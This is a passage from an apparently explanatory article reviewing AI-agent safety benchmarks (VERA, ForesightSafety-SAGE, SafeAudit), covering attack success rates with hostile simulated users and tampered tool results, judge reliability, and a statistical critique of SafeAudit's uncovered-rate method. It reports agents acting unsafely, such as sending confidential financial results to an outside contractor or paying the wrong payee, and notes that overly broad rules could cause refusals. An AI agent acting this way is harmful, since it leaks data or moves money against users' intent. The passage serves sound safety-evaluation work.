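VERA also has a harmless version of every test. Agents running in OpenClaw, Hermes, Codex and Claude Code, with models that included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, passed only 70.5 per cent of these. Some failures were the agents' fault, but Feng and colleagues acknowledge that others may be due to errors in the starting state or the check. The attacks succeeded in 90.6 per cent of runs when the simulated user was hostile, and in 93.9 per cent when the attacker could also alter tool results. These rates are for whole runs, in which a model had up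 to ten turns to adapt the attack, rather than for single requests.

### How people checked the generated tests

| | SIRAJ | VERA | ForesightSafety-SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 1,920 seed cases | 1,600 base cases | 1,072 scenarios |
| Test cases | no human rating | no human rating | 160 rated by two people |
| Safety verdicts | 100 traces, 94% agreement with the judge | no human check | 160 traces, 78% agreement with the judge |

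VERA's programs always give the same verdict on the same evidence, but the verdict can still be wrong. VERA also runs the program only if the attacking model reports success, so it would record a safe run if the assistant did harm that the attacking model didn't detect.

In *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, reviewers rated a sample of scenarios for realism, choice of tools and fit with the risk category. In 95.9 per cent of their judgments, all three ratings were at least "acceptable". However, the scenarios were selected in the order left after filtering, not at random, so if that order reflected the filter's quality scores, the reviewers saw the best ones.

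The safety verdicts were less certain. Two people labelled each of the 160 traces and agreed on 80 per cent. Where they agreed, GPT-5.4 gave the same verdict 85 per cent of the time. The 12 agents acted unsafely in 47.1 per cent of episodes on average, but with this much disagreement, small differences between agents mean little. Large differences are more convincing, such as the gap between two Claude models with rates below 10 per cent and Llama 3.3 70B, which exceeded 80 per cent.

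### Using new tests to audit a benchmark

Chen and colleagues built SafeAudit to estimate what an existing benchmark misses. It works in four steps:

1. **Write new cases.** A language model reads the tool descriptions and lists 25 multi-step workflows in which the agent could go wrong. It turns each into 20 concrete cases, for 500 in each environment.
2. **Turn the benchmark into rules.** A language model writes a rule to prevent the failure in each benchmark case. A program selects the rule that makes the most cases safe, then the one that helps most with the remainder, and so on. People remove redundant rules, which leaves 7 to 20 for each environment.
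3. **Try the rules on the new cases.** The agent receives a rule and attempts each case. SafeAudit drops any case that the judge labels safe and tries the next rule on the others.
4. **Count the cases that are left.**

uncovered rate = cases still unsafe after the last rule ÷ all new cases

Chen and colleagues call the property of surviving every rule "rule resistance". One of their examples resembles the failure with the two Danas. A user asks an email agent to forward confidential financial results to the billing head. The search returns an employee and an outside contractor, and the agent sends the results to the contractor. The case will survive if the benchmark's only relevant rule requires the agent to confirm that the right file is attached. A rule that requires the agent to ask when a search returns several people should remove it.

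Chen and colleagues applied SafeAudit to four environments from each of three benchmarks. The table shows the average uncovered rates:

| Benchmark | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench | 60% | 59% | 20% |
| AgentHarm | 16% | 8% | 15% |
| ToolSafety | 60% | 22% | 22% |

The paper concludes that existing benchmarks miss more than 20 per cent of unsafe patterns. The share missed averages 31 per cent across the 36 combinations of model and environment, but it is below 20 per cent in 17 of them, including all 12 for AgentHarm.

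These models are small and old. Chen and colleagues also tested five stronger models on five environments from Agent-SafetyBench. The rate ranged from 27.8 to 46.4 per cent for Qwen3-32B, but only from 6.6 to 13.4 per cent for GPT-5, a model from 2025.

The cases are also less benign than described. Chen and colleagues do not assume a malicious user, and attribute the harm to the agent's poor handling of benign or ambiguous requests. But their instructions to the model that generates the cases allow manipulated users and outsiders who impersonate trusted organisations. In some scenarios, the user has also given up the right to confirm a choice. If the user tells the bank's assistant to choose between the two Danas without asking, it is debatable whether a wrong guess is the assistant's fault.

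### What the uncovered rate depends on

The uncovered rate depends on the model as well as the benchmark. A model that ignores a good rule makes the benchmark look incomplete, while a cautious model may handle a new case safely without help from the rules. An incapable model may also look safe because it can't complete the harmful action. This might partly explain Llama's low rates, since without rules it completed only 56 to 72 per cent of harmless tasks, compared with 84 to 92 per cent for GPT-4o-mini.

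The uncovered rate also depends on the generator. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent and the same benchmarks, the average uncovered rate over the 12 environments was 45 per cent for SafeAudit's cases, 30 per cent for cases from an adapted version of SIRAJ, and 23 per cent for cases that a model wrote directly. SafeAudit instructs the generating model to discard patterns that simple rules would easily block. This is a sensible way to look for gaps, but it makes the uncovered rate a poor estimate of their size.

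The main judge was a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with a reported accuracy of 91.5 per cent. When GPT-4.1 replaced it, the uncovered rate for SafeAudit's cases fell from 56.4 to 45.8 per cent in the email environment but rose from 37.8 to 43.6 per cent in the banking one. SafeAudit did better than direct generation under both judges, so its advantage is more reliable than the exact rates.

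Very broad rules could also make a benchmark look complete, because an assistant that had to refuse every payment would never pay the wrong person. Chen and colleagues checked whether their rules were too broad by running 25 harmless tasks in each of four environments. The rules reduced the success rate by five percentage points on average, so they did not cause widespread refusal.

### One run for each rule

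SafeAudit's published procedure runs each case once under each rule, and a single safe verdict removes the case permanently. Suppose a benchmark produces ten rules that have no effect on a new case. If the runs are independent, a case that is unsafe with probability *p* survives all ten with probability *p*¹⁰:

| Unsafe on each run | Survives ten useless rules |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
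| 90% | 34.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

If the assistant pays the landlord on 70 per cent of runs, SafeAudit would almost certainly count that failure as covered, although no rule addresses it. Random variation therefore hides gaps and favours benchmarks with more rules. A case that is unsafe on 90 per cent of runs has a 48 per cent chance of staying unsafe through tests with seven rules that have no effect, but only a 12 per cent chance with 20.

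The surviving cases are probably unsafe almost every time. With GPT-4o-mini, 56.4 per cent of the 500 email cases survived 12 rules. That would require an unsafe rate of about 95 per cent across all the cases, or a rate close to 100 per cent in somewhat more than half of them. The judge could also have repeated the same mistake on the same cases.

Chance can also create a false gap. If a rule reduces the unsafe rate on a case from 100 to 20 per cent, the case still has a one in five chance of surviving that rule. The procedure also starts with every generated case without first checking which are unsafe when there are no rules, so a case that was never dangerous drops out immediately and counts as covered.

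It is also unclear whether the agent ever has all the rules at once. The paper's text describes adding them one after another, but its algorithm gives the agent one rule at a time. With one rule at a time, shuffling the rules should change the results only by chance, with a standard deviation of at most 2.2 percentage points if the 500 cases vary independently. Chen and colleagues shuffled the rules and found a standard deviation between 5.2 and 8.8 points. Either the rules accumulated in practice, or something else changed between the repeats.

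A better test would run every case several times under three conditions: with no rules, with all the benchmark's rules together, and with the same number of irrelevant rules. If the payment to the landlord happened in about 70 per cent of runs under each condition, the gap would be real. For 500 cases, ten runs per condition would total 15,000 runs, compared with at most 6,000 for SafeAudit's procedure with 12 rules.

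### Near-duplicates and shared blind spots

The 500 cases in a SafeAudit environment come from 25 workflows, so they provide less evidence than 500 unrelated cases. How much less depends on how similarly the agent behaves on cases from the same workflow. If the correlation between those results were 0.5, the usual correction would be

500 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.5) ≈ 48

An estimate of 50 per cent would then have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points instead of 4. Testers can allow for this by reporting results for each workflow and treating the workflow as the unit of comparison.

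A larger suite may also repeat familiar failures without covering new ones. Chen and colleagues found that the uncovered rate rose as they increased the number of cases from 10 to 100, and interpreted this as growing coverage. But a rate should not rise systematically just because a random sample is larger. The number of distinct failures would be a better measure. By their three labels, more than half of the surviving cases in most environments were new to the benchmark. That is better evidence of variety, though a language model assigned the labels, and a case counted as new if even one label differed.

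Labels can't reveal a kind of failure that the generating model leaves out. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, GPT-5.4 expanded the scenarios, played the attacker and acted as the main judge. If it treated paying the first matching payee as normal, it might not write a test for that mistake or flag it in a trace. Three other judges, two of them from outside OpenAI, mostly agreed with GPT-5.4, but they only judged scenarios that it had helped to create. Seeds from real incidents protect better against this, because they can include mistakes that the model would not have generated.

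### Do amplified tests predict failures in use?

None of these four studies compared its generated tests with failures in deployed agents. Their simulated settings are also simpler than real ones. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their test agents lack the large collections of code, websites and files that real agents work with. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* notes that its simulations can't fully reproduce unreliable tools or ambiguous surroundings. It recommends moving selected scenarios to test versions of real applications, and then to limited, monitored use with human approval for consequential actions.

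Longer tests can also expose more unsafe behaviour. When *ForesightSafety-SAGE* raised the turn limit from four to ten on 180 scenarios, the unsafe rate rose from 43.3 to 49.4 per cent. For scenarios testing reliability over many steps, it rose from 62.9 to 80.0 per cent.

Even a realistic suite doesn't show how often the assistant fails in real use, because the generator determines how often each situation appears in the tests. Suppose the assistant pays the wrong person in half of the tests where two payees have the same name, and this situation arises in one real request in 10,000. The failure would then affect about one request in 20,000. To estimate the overall failure rate, the bank would need to know how common each situation is in its customers' requests.

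Developers could use old incidents to test whether amplification predicts new failures. They would generate a suite from failures reported before a chosen date, freeze it, and count how many of the failure types reported later it exposes. Comparing it with a suite of the same size that a model wrote without any known failures would show whether starting from known failures helped.
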